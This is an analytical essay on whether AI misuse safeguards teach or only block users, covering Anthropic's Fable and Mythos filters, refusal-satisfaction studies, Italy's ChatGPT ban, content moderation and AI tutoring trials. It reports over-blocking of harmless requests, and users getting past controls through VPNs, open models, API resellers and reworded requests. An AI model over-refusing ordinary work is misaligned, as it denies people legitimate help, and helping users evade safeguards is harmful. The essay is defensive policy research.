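In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions in those fields.

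Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable's filters block high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as attacking a system to test its defenses, and most biology research tasks. The user usually still gets an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up this fallback themselves.

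Giving a user a weaker model's answer limits the help they get without cutting them off. A biology student with an ordinary question may find the answer good enough. Someone planning an attack may find it much less useful, but may not look for another model because they have received some kind of answer. The idea that they would stop looking is a guess, since a count of blocked requests does not measure what users did next.

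Applicants for Mythos go through one of two verification programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. The cybersecurity program also covers other models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Business customers can also use Mythos through a product that scans code for security flaws, even if they are outside the cybersecurity program. In that case Anthropic restricts the task instead of checking the applicant.

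Drivers earn the removal of an interlock by behaving well while restrained, but applicants qualify for Mythos through the work they do. A low rate of misuse among Mythos users would therefore partly reflect who was admitted, just as the low reoffense rate among Swedish interlock volunteers partly reflects who entered that program. It would not show that users had learned anything from Fable's safeguards.

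Anthropic has loosened Fable's filters at least twice. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce mistaken ones. It still blocked work that could also help an attacker, in fields such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the earlier blocks concerned cybersecurity.

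Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. If users sent the same requests to both versions, this can be true only if at least 55% of Fable 5.1's blocks were unnecessary. That is quite possible, because a cautious filter will stop many harmless requests for each dangerous one, just as most interlock lockouts involve drivers below the usual legal limit. But a drop in blocks doesn't show whether the filter has become more accurate or just more permissive.

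The US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted the controls. Both models returned on July 1, 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases, a new filter in Fable 5 stopped the circumvention technique that had prompted the controls. This figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against a new one.

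### What people say about refusals

Most research on users' reactions to refusals measures opinions. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 Americans eight chatbot exchanges each to rate. The exchanges covered offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy.

The researchers gave participants a motive for each question. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a book, or someone looking for jokes to turn against a particular group. The participant then saw one of five kinds of answer, which an AI model had written in advance:

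| Answer | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | A short statement that the chatbot can't answer |
| Explained refusal | A refusal with a reason |
| Redirection | A refusal with an offer of related, safer information |
| Partial compliance | General information with no usable detail, and no mention of refusing |
| Full compliance | A complete answer |

Participants liked full compliance best, even when assigned a harmful motive. Direct refusals got the worst ratings. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, less than half as much as direct refusal did. The assigned motive by itself explained almost none of the variation in ratings, although participants assigned a harmful motive reacted somewhat more negatively to refusals than those assigned a harmless one.

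The study then tested nine AI models and found that they used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial compliance last. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent.

This conclusion goes too far. The study measured how pleasant a safeguard was, not how much misuse it prevented, and the researchers note that detecting intent accurately would still be valuable. The participants were also role-playing. Someone who really wants to harass a colleague may respond to a vague answer by asking again, which the participants could not do.

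Another drawback of partial compliance is that it works by looking like cooperation, so users may not realize that the model has held something back. A driver, by contrast, can hardly fail to notice a lockout. Users who don't notice may be less likely to try another model, but they also can't learn where the limit is.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied repeated refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people 18 questions with AI answers, some correct and some deliberately false. The system refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Some groups that saw refusals also got a brief explanation, either that the system had not found enough information or that the information conflicted.

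| Average satisfaction with a refusal (1–5) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals in 18 answers | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals in 18 answers | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Explanations clearly helped when refusals were rare. With four refusals, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. This may be partly because an excuse becomes less convincing with repetition, but the study can't confirm this because it presented the refusals in random order and did not analyze how reactions changed from one to the next.

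Even the best score in the table is below 2 out of 5. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. A provider that trained its model only on user satisfaction could therefore get a model that guesses when it should refuse.

The dissatisfaction did not extend to the other answers, though. Participants who saw two explained refusals gave an average rating of 3.21 across all 18 answers, compared with 3.38 in the group with no refusals. Replacing two answers rated 3.38 with two refusals rated 1.91 would lower the average by 0.16, which is about the size of the difference. Ratings of the system overall, which included whether people intended to use it again, also did not differ significantly between the groups.

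People with a strong dislike of uncertainty were the exception. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. If refusals cause anyone to switch models, these people may be among the first to do so. But Nahar and colleagues did not give participants another model to use, and they leave the effect of refusals on later behavior to future research.

These refusals were also about missing knowledge, not misuse. People may accept a refusal more readily when the system lacks the answer than when it has the answer and withholds it, so the results are only a rough guide to how people react to a safety filter.

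These ratings may not predict what users do. The British speed-limiter trials changed drivers' stated intentions but not their later speeding. Users may likewise accept a refusal they called frustrating, or put the same question to another model after a refusal they rated as reasonable.

### What people did when Italy blocked ChatGPT

Some of the best evidence on what users do when stopped comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023. Access returned at the end of the month.

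Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for signs that people were getting around Italy's ChatGPT ban. They collected daily figures for 25 European Union countries on Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and on the number of people using Tor, an anonymity network. They then compared Italy with a weighted mix of the other countries, chosen to match Italy before the ban. By these measures, the use of circumvention tools in Italy rose significantly.

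The VPN search and Tor figures measure behavior, but not how many people got back into ChatGPT. People can search for a VPN without using one, and neither set of figures shows which services people visited. Both cover all internet users in Italy, so they can't show what any particular group did.

The same researchers also studied more than 8,000 professional software developers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among developers who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days of the ban, about half the average of 2.4%. Over the next three business days studied, the difference was no longer significant.

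Kreitmeir and Raschky have only thin evidence for their suggestion that developers lost time finding ways around the ban and then went back to work as usual, which would mean the ban was almost useless within a week. The 95% interval for the first fall runs from about 9% to 91%, and the interval for the later days still includes a fall of about 45%. Three other measures of these developers' activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for developers who listed no organization. They write in the abstract that Italian developers' output fell by around 50%, but this is true only of releases by one of the two groups.

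*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) also found a sudden jump in circumvention activity, but notes that many organizations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so people probably used them mainly at home and on their own devices. Yet the fall and apparent recovery in releases appeared among developers who belonged to an organization, and they may have been the least able to use a VPN at work. They could have switched to a personal laptop, used a different AI tool or worked without one.

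The later paper also found that less experienced developers at first produced more and better work during the ban. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT had been distracting them. In one analysis, *Beyond Code* (2025) instead found that developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. The papers differ in their measures and samples, and together they don't support a firm conclusion about how the ban affected people's work.

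*Beyond Code* explains that circumvention dilutes the measured effect of a ban, because developers who got around it still count as banned. Drivers who don't install the device have the same effect in interlock trials. If a quarter of the affected developers had kept using ChatGPT, a measured fall of 8.7% would imply a fall of about 11.6% among the rest.

The Italian ban also differed from most controls on misuse because it blocked ordinary people's everyday use, and few of them would have felt guilty about getting around it. When a filter stops people from doing something harmful, they may have stronger reasons to persist, or may give up because they know they are in the wrong. The Italian figures still suggest that people who want to get around an AI control start looking for a way within days.

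### Moving to another account or model

Displacement is a problem for every control in the table at the start of this section. Suppose people attempt 100 harmful tasks a month on one company's model, and a new filter stops 80 of them. If the users take 50 of those 80 to another model and succeed with 30, the filter has prevented only 50 harmful tasks. The company would still count 80, because it could not see the 30 that succeeded elsewhere.

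An employer that forbids AI can block a service on its own computers and network, but staff can still use personal accounts on their phones. The employer then no longer has a record of what they share with the service, so a ban meant to protect confidential information could put more of it at risk.

When surveyed, staff may not admit to using personal AI accounts despite a workplace ban. Even honest answers would not show that the ban caused this use, since staff whose employers allow AI may also use personal accounts. A better study would measure personal account use before and after a ban and compare the change with that at similar employers without a ban.

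AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have closed for misuse. These reports show what people attempted, but they cover only cases that the companies detected and chose to describe. After a ban, a provider usually can't tell whether the user gave up, opened an account in another name or moved to a competitor, so a fall in detected misuse after a wave of bans could mean any of the three.

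In a November 2026 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency described attackers combining automated hacking tools, originally built to test defenses, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

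These two sources of AI weaken different controls. People can download an open model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them or close their account. They can also alter the model so that it refuses less. A reseller sells access to a model that still runs on a provider's computers, so the model's trained refusals and the provider's filters may still work. But a ban applies only to the reseller's account, so the attacker can buy access from someone else.

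The NCSC's report shows that attackers have alternatives to ordinary accounts with the main providers. It is weaker evidence of displacement, because the agency does not say that these attackers first tried a restricted model and were blocked. Some may have chosen open models because they were cheap. To show displacement, a researcher would need to find that attacks using open models rose after a provider tightened its controls, and by more than they would have otherwise.

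In the same account, the NCSC says the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Attacks like these evidently don't require the most capable model, so restricting that model may do little to stop them. The restriction could still prevent attacks that do require it, because people who switch to a weaker model can't complete them.

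### The missing removal test

Several AI controls have ended or been loosened on known dates, which researchers need in order to test the effects of removing a control. They have not yet published such a test.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT came closest to a test of what users do after a restriction is lifted. Researchers could have compared Italian developers with French and Austrian ones in the months after access returned, to see whether the ban had left the Italians using ChatGPT less. But the GitHub data that Kreitmeir and Raschky analyzed end on April 11, while the ban was still in force. Even a longer study would have tested only whether people lose the habit of using AI, not whether they misuse it.

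The August change to Fable 5's biology filter would reveal little about how people misuse a model once a restraint is removed. Anthropic could compare the same accounts before and after, but the change was meant to stop blocking harmless work, and the filter still blocked the most worrying requests. A rise in biology questions afterward would mostly come from legitimate users returning.

Age limits may offer a better way to study what happens when a restriction is removed. When a provider gives teenagers a restricted version, the restriction ends on their 18th birthday, however they have behaved. Researchers could compare people who turned 18 just before the provider introduced the restricted version, and so never had it, with people who turned 18 a year later. If both groups behaved alike at 19, the restriction probably had no lasting effect. The main weakness is that AI models and the ways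 people use them change a great deal in a year.

A randomized trial would be more convincing. It would have to test a fairly minor kind of misuse, such as writing fake product reviews, because no responsible provider would switch off its safeguards against biological weapons for an experiment. The provider would randomly assign new users either to a filter that blocks these requests or to an identical filter that only records them. After three months, it would stop blocking for everyone on the same day and continue recording for another six months.

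Such a trial would have an important advantage over the interlock studies, which lose the device's log when the device is removed. An AI provider can keep its filter recording after lifting the restraint, and so measure the same behavior in the same way before and after. Anthropic already requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring on Fable by default. That is too short for a six-month follow-up, but the provider could keep a monthly count for each account without keeping the conversations.

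The filter's measured effect would depend on whether the provider counted requests or users. A user whose request succeeds has no reason to repeat it, while a blocked user may try five different wordings. Counting requests would then make the filter appear to encourage misuse. Counting users who attempted the task at least once in a month would avoid this.

The trial's analysis would also need to include people who stopped using the service. Otherwise, the most determined misusers could leave the blocked group for another model, and the filter would seem to have changed the behavior of those who stayed. To find out where people went, the researchers could pay some users in both groups for permission to record which AI services they use. People who agree may behave better than those who don't, so the results would probably understate displacement.

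A large provider would have enough users for the trial. If 5% of users who had never faced the block attempted the task in a given month after its removal, the trial would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting reduction to 4%. Outside researchers could hardly run such a trial without a provider's cooperation, since only the provider can switch the filter on and off and see what its users ask for.

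## Whether warnings, explanations and guided help teach users

No published study has tested how people behave after an AI safeguard against misuse is removed, but researchers have studied other digital controls that give people some guidance as well as stopping them. For example, Facebook deletes a comment and warns its author, a pornography site responds to an illegal search with a warning, and an AI tutor gives a hint instead of the answer. Facebook users break fewer rules for at least a few weeks after a deletion and a warning, but it is unclear whether they have learned the rule. In the best-known trial of a hint-only tutor, students who used it did no better on a later math exam than students who had practiced without AI.

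A platform may record fewer violations after a warning because users learned the norm and began to follow it, because they learned what the platform detects and found another way to say the same thing, or because they left. Counting their later posts will show whether they left. Telling the other two explanations apart is harder because it requires a measure independent of the platform's detection system, such as having people read a sample of posts.

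### Deleted comments on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) analyzed 412 million Facebook comments that 1.3 million American adults posted between June and August 2022. Cheng worked for Meta, which owns Facebook.

A classifier scores how likely each comment is to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from the default view. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author. The study compared people whose comments scored just above each threshold with people whose comments scored just below it, much as BOCSAR's evaluation compared drivers near the .15 alcohol limit.

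The table shows the effect of a deletion on people with no recent violation. The counts are cumulative, so the 28-day row includes the first week.

| Days after the deletion | Reduction in comments hidden or deleted (95% interval) | Reduction in comments and posts written (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.15) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.0) |
| 14 | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.20) | 5.7 (2.2 to 9.3) |
| 21 | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.27) | 4.0 (−1.5 to 9.4) |
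| 28 | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) | 2.0 (−6.1 to 10.1) |

People whose comments fell just below the deletion threshold wrote about 13 comments in the following week, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 of them. Compared with this baseline, a deletion reduced violations by about half and commenting by about a third. Some of this drop in violations came from people commenting less, but violations per comment also fell by about a quarter.

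The researchers conclude that the effect on rule-breaking lasted while the effect on commenting wore off. The figures support this only in part. If a deletion had prevented 0.12 violations every week, the total after four weeks would be 0.47, more than twice the actual figure. Most of the benefit seems to have come in the first week. The lesson may have faded after that, or people may have been in a heated argument that week and would have calmed down anyway. The later rows also cover fewer people, with 60,175 at 28 days compared with 162,149 at 7 days.

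The penalty evidently worked even on repeat offenders. Facebook also suspended them from posting for a day, and they had 0.28 fewer violations over 28 days (interval 0.07 to 0.48).

These users mostly did not leave, since there was no clear reduction in their commenting after three or four weeks. It is harder to tell whether they learned the norm, because the study counted comments that Facebook hid or deleted. Someone who had learned to word threats so that the classifier missed them would appear to have stopped making them.

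Facebook also kept the classifier running, so the study can't show what happens when the restraint is removed. It measures whether being caught once changes the behavior of people who know they can be caught again. Fear of being caught again could explain the whole effect.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on what its author did next. Facebook warned users only when it deleted a comment, so this result fits the idea that people have to notice a restraint for it to change their later behavior. But Facebook hides comments at a lower score than it deletes them, and hiding more serious comments might have had an effect.

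Deletions also helped in a way unrelated to teaching. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, a deletion reduced later violations by 0.95, from an average of about 1.5, and nearly all of that reduction remained when the researchers left out the original author. Facebook gave the other participants no sign that it had deleted anything, so they could not have learned a rule from it. They probably behaved better because they no longer had a threatening comment to reply to.

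### Explanations on Reddit

Reddit's communities have their own moderators, who sometimes explain why they removed a post. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined a sample of 32 million posts. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having a later post removed, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

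The second result is encouraging for AI providers, because they could only explain refusals automatically. But moderators may be more likely to explain their decisions to users who seem well-meaning, and those users might have behaved better anyway.

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), a separate survey, found that users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. Explanations may therefore make people less likely to leave, although this survey, like those on AI refusals, is evidence about attitudes.

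A newer study by Shan and Qiu provides better evidence that some users learn the norm. According to *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026), they followed about 10,000 users and 99,000 posts in 40 communities. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their posts received more upvotes, especially if a moderator had explained the decision. Upvotes come from other users, so someone who had only learned to avoid detection by moderators or their software would have no obvious reason to receive more of them.

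This is still an association. A removal usually follows one of a person's worse posts, so the next few would probably be better anyway. The norms may also be minor, such as how to word a title or which topics a community allows.

The largest Reddit study separates leaving from the other responses. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analyzed 11.8 million moderation events involving 9.3 million users from 2021 to 2025. They estimated how likely each user was to show one of three responses:

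| Response | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Self-censorship | An unusually large drop in posting |
| Resistance | An unusually high rate of further moderation |
| Compliance | Neither of these |

By this definition, a user who keeps posting and learns to get past the moderators counts as complying. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether people who keep posting because of explanations follow the norm or get around it.

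In one study, users complied most and self-censored least after a bot moderated them. They withdrew most after a message from a shared "modteam" account, which names no individual moderator. However, bots may handle simpler violations, and the study had no comparison group of similar, unmoderated users.

Its most relevant result for AI safeguards is that longer explanations were associated with less resistance when the violation was routine but could backfire when it was serious. In serious cases, messages that appealed to the good of others or used emotional emphasis did better. Only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and context tested remained significant after correction for the number of tests, so the details need confirmation. Still, the results suggest that an explanation that helps someone format a post correctly may not help with a threat.

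### Warnings about illegal material

In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) tested warnings that reach people just before they do something harmful. They built a honeypot, a fake website that records who tries to enter, and presented it as offering "barely legal" pornography, a stand-in for child sexual abuse material. They randomly assigned 419 people who sought out the site to go straight to its landing page or to see one of four warnings first. The warnings covered topics such as harm to viewers, harm to victims and police being able to track visitors.

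CrimeSolutions rates warnings of this kind as effective, based on more than one study. In a related trial described in its review, a fake site offered free pornography to users who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The researchers randomly assigned 528 men aged 18 to 32 to three groups. Of those who saw one version of the warning, 43% clicked to enter the site, compared with 60% of those who saw no warning, a relative reduction of more than a quarter.

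Random assignment makes this good evidence that a warning can stop a visit. But the researchers measured only a single click and did not follow the men afterward. Some may have realized that sharing such images was wrong, while others may have feared getting caught or looked for a site without a warning, and all of them would count as successes.

A real pornography site used a similar warning over a much longer period. From March 2022, people in the UK who searched Pornhub for child sexual abuse material saw a warning and a chatbot called reThink, which directed them to Stop It Now, a confidential support service. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that worked on the project, says they appeared when a search included any of more than 28,000 banned terms. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, maintains the list.

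Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, report that the chatbot had appeared 2.8 million times by August 2023. It led to 1,656 requests for more information and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, or about one visit for every 5,700 appearances. The helpline identified 68 callers who had used the chatbot. The share of people who sought help was higher than the rate per appearance, because the same person could trigger the chatbot many times. Even a few people getting help could prevent serious harm.

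Searches for abuse material fell during the trial, and most sessions that triggered a warning appeared to include no further search of this kind. It is unclear how much of this was due to the warning, because the evaluation could not show how many users would have stopped after one search anyway. It also counted sessions rather than people, so someone who came back the next day or went to another site would not show up as having continued.

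In *reThink Chatbot*, the evaluators' presentation, Scanlan also reports that the effect diminished over time and recommends changing the warning page to increase engagement. People may pay less attention to a message they have seen before. Aylo also has to keep updating its list of terms, which suggests that the words people use in these searches change. Some of the fall in searches could therefore come from users learning to avoid the words that trigger the warning.

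### Practicing math with AI, then losing it

The clearest test of what happens when guided help is removed comes from a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes four 90-minute math sessions with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without notes or AI. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

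The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups for the practice stage. One group used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, which would give students the answer if they asked. Another used the same model, instructed to offer hints without revealing the answer. The control group had only their textbook and notes. This is a removal test because the groups were similar at the start, only two of them practiced with AI, and all three then took the same exam without it.

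The table gives the differences in score on a scale from 0 to 1. The control group averaged 0.28 in practice and 0.32 in the exam. The last column comes from a reanalysis in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026).

| Comparison | Practice | Exam | 95% interval for the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot v no AI | +0.137 | −0.054 | −0.124 to 0.015 |
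| Hint tutor v no AI | +0.361 | −0.004 | −0.042 to 0.033 |
| Hint tutor v plain chatbot | +0.224 | +0.050 | −0.020 to 0.120 |

Students who used the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Students who used the hint tutor scored 127% higher in practice and almost exactly the same in the exam. The tutor's limit on giving answers seems to have prevented a loss, but as far as the exam could show, its users learned no more than students with a textbook.

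The hint tutor's 0.050 advantage over the plain one is the relevant figure for a school that is going to give students a chatbot anyway, but for a school deciding whether to use AI at all, the relevant figure is the −0.004 difference between the hint tutor and no AI.

The loss is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The researchers assigned whole classes, not individual students, and the main analysis covered only 44 classes. With so few, the usual formulas understate the uncertainty. Six of the 13 plain-chatbot classes also had teachers with no class in another group, which makes it harder to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's. After correcting for the small number of classes, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues still found clear gains during practice, but they could not rule out that the plain chatbot did no harm, or that the two tutors had the same effect on the exam.

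The hint tutor's interval is narrower but still runs from about 13% below the control group's exam score to 10% above it, so a modest benefit or harm is possible. The exam also took place minutes after practice, so the trial didn't measure what students remembered a week later.

The tutors also differed in more than their willingness to give answers. The hint tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. When the researchers asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?", the students' most common message, it was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues argue that students did worse mainly because they used the chatbot as a "crutch", not because it misled them. They found that students did not do significantly worse on an exam problem when the chatbot often reasoned incorrectly about the matching practice problem. This makes their explanation more likely,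 but a better test would give both tutors the correct solutions.

Like the drivers in the British speed-limiter trials, the students were poor judges of their own progress. Those who used the hint tutor thought it had improved their exam results, and those who used the plain chatbot did not notice that they had done worse.

The trial tests what students know after losing the AI, not how they use AI once the limit is gone. To test how they use it, the researchers would have had to give the hint group a plain chatbot afterward and count how many students asked it for the answer. If most did, the limit would have stopped students from seeking answers only while it was in place, regardless of their exam results.

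### Newer studies of AI and learning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 people in total, that support the idea that a plain chatbot can do harm. In the second, which corrected a flaw in how the first excluded participants, adults solved 11 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 71% of them, and the control group solved 77%.

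The assistant in this experiment was accurate because it had the solution to each problem, so the loss did not come from wrong answers. The researchers also asked people in the AI group how they had used it:

| Group | Number of people | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
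| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

As in Turkey, people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the high score among those who ignored it suggests that more able or more motivated people made different choices, although the groups had similar scores in a short test at the start. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and pay did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have had little reason to try once the assistant was gone.

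In a different kind of task, a plain chatbot helped. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterward. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although the difference was only borderline significant (p = .068). Cheating may explain some of the first gain, since students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

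The result may differ because the students had to read and understand new material, and more than half of those with access to AI asked it to explain concepts. A few used it only to write the essay. Their essays were rated much higher than the control group's at first, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without AI. This group was very small, so the size of the change is uncertain.

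The most useful evidence on guidance comes from six experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners toward a particular way of using the same AI tool. In four, including the Turkish trial, steering people to work with the AI instead of handing it the task raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The gain in the Turkish trial is relative to the plain chatbot, so it is the same avoided loss already described.

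One of these four used only written guidance, so it may be possible to teach people to use AI well without restricting it. But in another experiment, by Franco and colleagues, written guidance made students less likely to paste questions into the AI without raising their exam scores.

Results from other tutoring studies are also mixed. Chen, Mackey and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 148 students a tutor that reviewed mathematical proofs, and found higher homework scores but no significant effect on exams. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a more positive result from a trial with 165 pupils in British schools. Pupils helped by an AI tutor were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem than those helped by a human tutor. But a person checked each of the AI tutor's messages, so the trial does not show how well the tutor would work alone.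 In undergraduate physics, Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class, according to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026).

Guided AI help can therefore teach users, but a rule against giving answers does not guarantee this on its own. The successful tutors also had carefully prepared teaching material or a person supervising them.

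### From homework to serious misuse

Most of these studies concern people who had their own reasons to learn. A student wants to pass the exam, and a Reddit user wants the community to accept their next post. Someone who asks an AI model for help with a cyberattack usually knows that it is forbidden, so the only useful thing they learn from an explanation of the rule is where the limit is, and they might use that to reword the request.

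The tutoring results are especially hard to apply to misuse. A hint-only tutor withholds the answer so that the student can work it out, but a safeguard against dangerous requests fails if it leaves users better able to do the task alone. The trials are more relevant to ordinary users who rely on AI too much.

The Facebook researchers could measure the effect only for comments close to the threshold. Facebook's rules cover threats and incitement, which are more serious than a badly formatted post, but many of these comments were probably angry remarks rather than plans for violence. The reThink trial did involve searches for illegal material, but its evidence of lasting change is the weakest because the evaluators could not follow individuals.

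An average effect can also hide a warning's failure to deter the most dangerous users. Suppose an AI provider warns 1,000 users after blocking a request, and 990 of them are curious or careless while 10 are determined to cause harm. If the warning persuades half of the first group to stop and none of the second, attempts will fall by almost half, but every dangerous user will still be trying. To measure the effect on serious misuse, the provider would have to track the most harmful requests separately, and there may be too few of them for a reliable estimate.

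The evidence is more relevant to common, less serious misuse, such as writing insulting messages or fake reviews. Many people who do these things may not have thought much about the harm, and may want to keep their accounts. A warning could plausibly change what they do for a few weeks, as it did on Facebook. None of these studies tested whether they would then behave differently on an AI model that gave no warnings.

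## Should AI safeguards teach users or only block them?

Research on ignition interlocks suggests an argument for AI safeguards that teach. Teaching here means anything intended to change what a user does later, such as an explanation, a warning or guided help. Blocking only withholds the answer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Interlocks mostly suppress drink-driving, and little of the effect lasts after removal.
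2. The effect fades because interlocks act on a driver's opportunity to drive drunk, not on the motive.
3. AI usage controls act in the same way.
4. Users will at some point reach AI without these controls.
5. Blocked users will then misuse it.
6. Teaching can prevent this.
7. AI safeguards should therefore teach.

The argument supports adding explanations and warnings to AI providers' blocks, mainly for common and fairly minor misuse, but not weakening the blocks themselves. It is weak for the most dangerous requests.

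### Why the effect of an interlock fades

The best evidence against step 1 is the second Maryland trial, in which drivers continued to offend less for two years after the restriction ended. But the two randomized trials together suggest a lasting reduction of a little under 20%, and possibly none, so it is still fair to say that interlocks mostly suppress offending. The Florida drivers who reoffended less after treatment had therapy as well as the device, so their results don't change this conclusion and, if anything, support the claim that teaching works.

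The claim that the effect fades because interlocks don't address motive is harder to defend. South Dakota's sobriety testing does address motive, through the threat of jail, yet most of its effect also seems to have faded within a year or two. A defender could reply that the program gave participants a motive to stay sober only while the testing continued.

That reply is convincing, but it changes the explanation. A restraint's effect fades when people's reason for holding back disappears with it, whether that reason was a locked ignition or the threat of jail. An AI warning about getting caught may therefore lose its effect, just as a block does, once the user moves to a service where nobody is watching. A warning's effect is more likely to last if it gives a reason that is still true there, such as the harm to a victim.

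### Whether AI controls work like interlocks

*Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013), a law review article on preventing crime by design, distinguishes ordinary laws, which tell people they "shouldn't" do something, from some technology, which ensures they "can't". A filter that silently withholds an answer resembles an interlock. The threat of an account ban is more like a law, because the user can still make the request and must decide whether to risk it. A refusal combines the two, since the model withholds the answer but can also explain why.

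The main objection to step 3 is that an AI model can give reasons. An interlock shows the driver little more than a failed reading, but a model can explain what is wrong with a request when the user makes it, and tailor the explanation to that request.

Many controls do not teach users why a request was refused. The partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested, for example, hide the refusal and so give the user no reason.

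Users may also misread the refusals they notice. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence. Someone who decides that the model is incompetent has a reason to try another model, but no new reason to drop the request. The comparison with interlocks is therefore accurate for hidden controls but only partly so for well-explained refusals.

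### Whether blocked users go on to misuse AI

An interlock order ends because the state wants to give the driver an ordinary license back. An AI provider has no such reason to switch off a filter, and a filter that stays on permanently doesn't need to change how users would behave without it. Rich discusses a similar case in cars. When he wrote, the US government and car manufacturers were developing an alcohol detection system that could go into every new vehicle. If every car had one, drivers' attitudes toward drunk driving would matter much less to other road users, because hardly anyone could drive drunk.

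A company's filter is permanent only on its own models, like an interlock that one manufacturer fits to all its cars while its competitors sell cars without one. British officials have already reported attackers using open models and resold access. Age limits also stop applying once users are old enough.

How much it matters whether safeguards teach users depends on the task. Almost any model can write a fake review, so people who want one will easily find a model that helps. If only the most capable models can help with a task, there may be no unrestricted alternative until other models catch up, so blocking the task can work in the meantime without changing anyone's mind.

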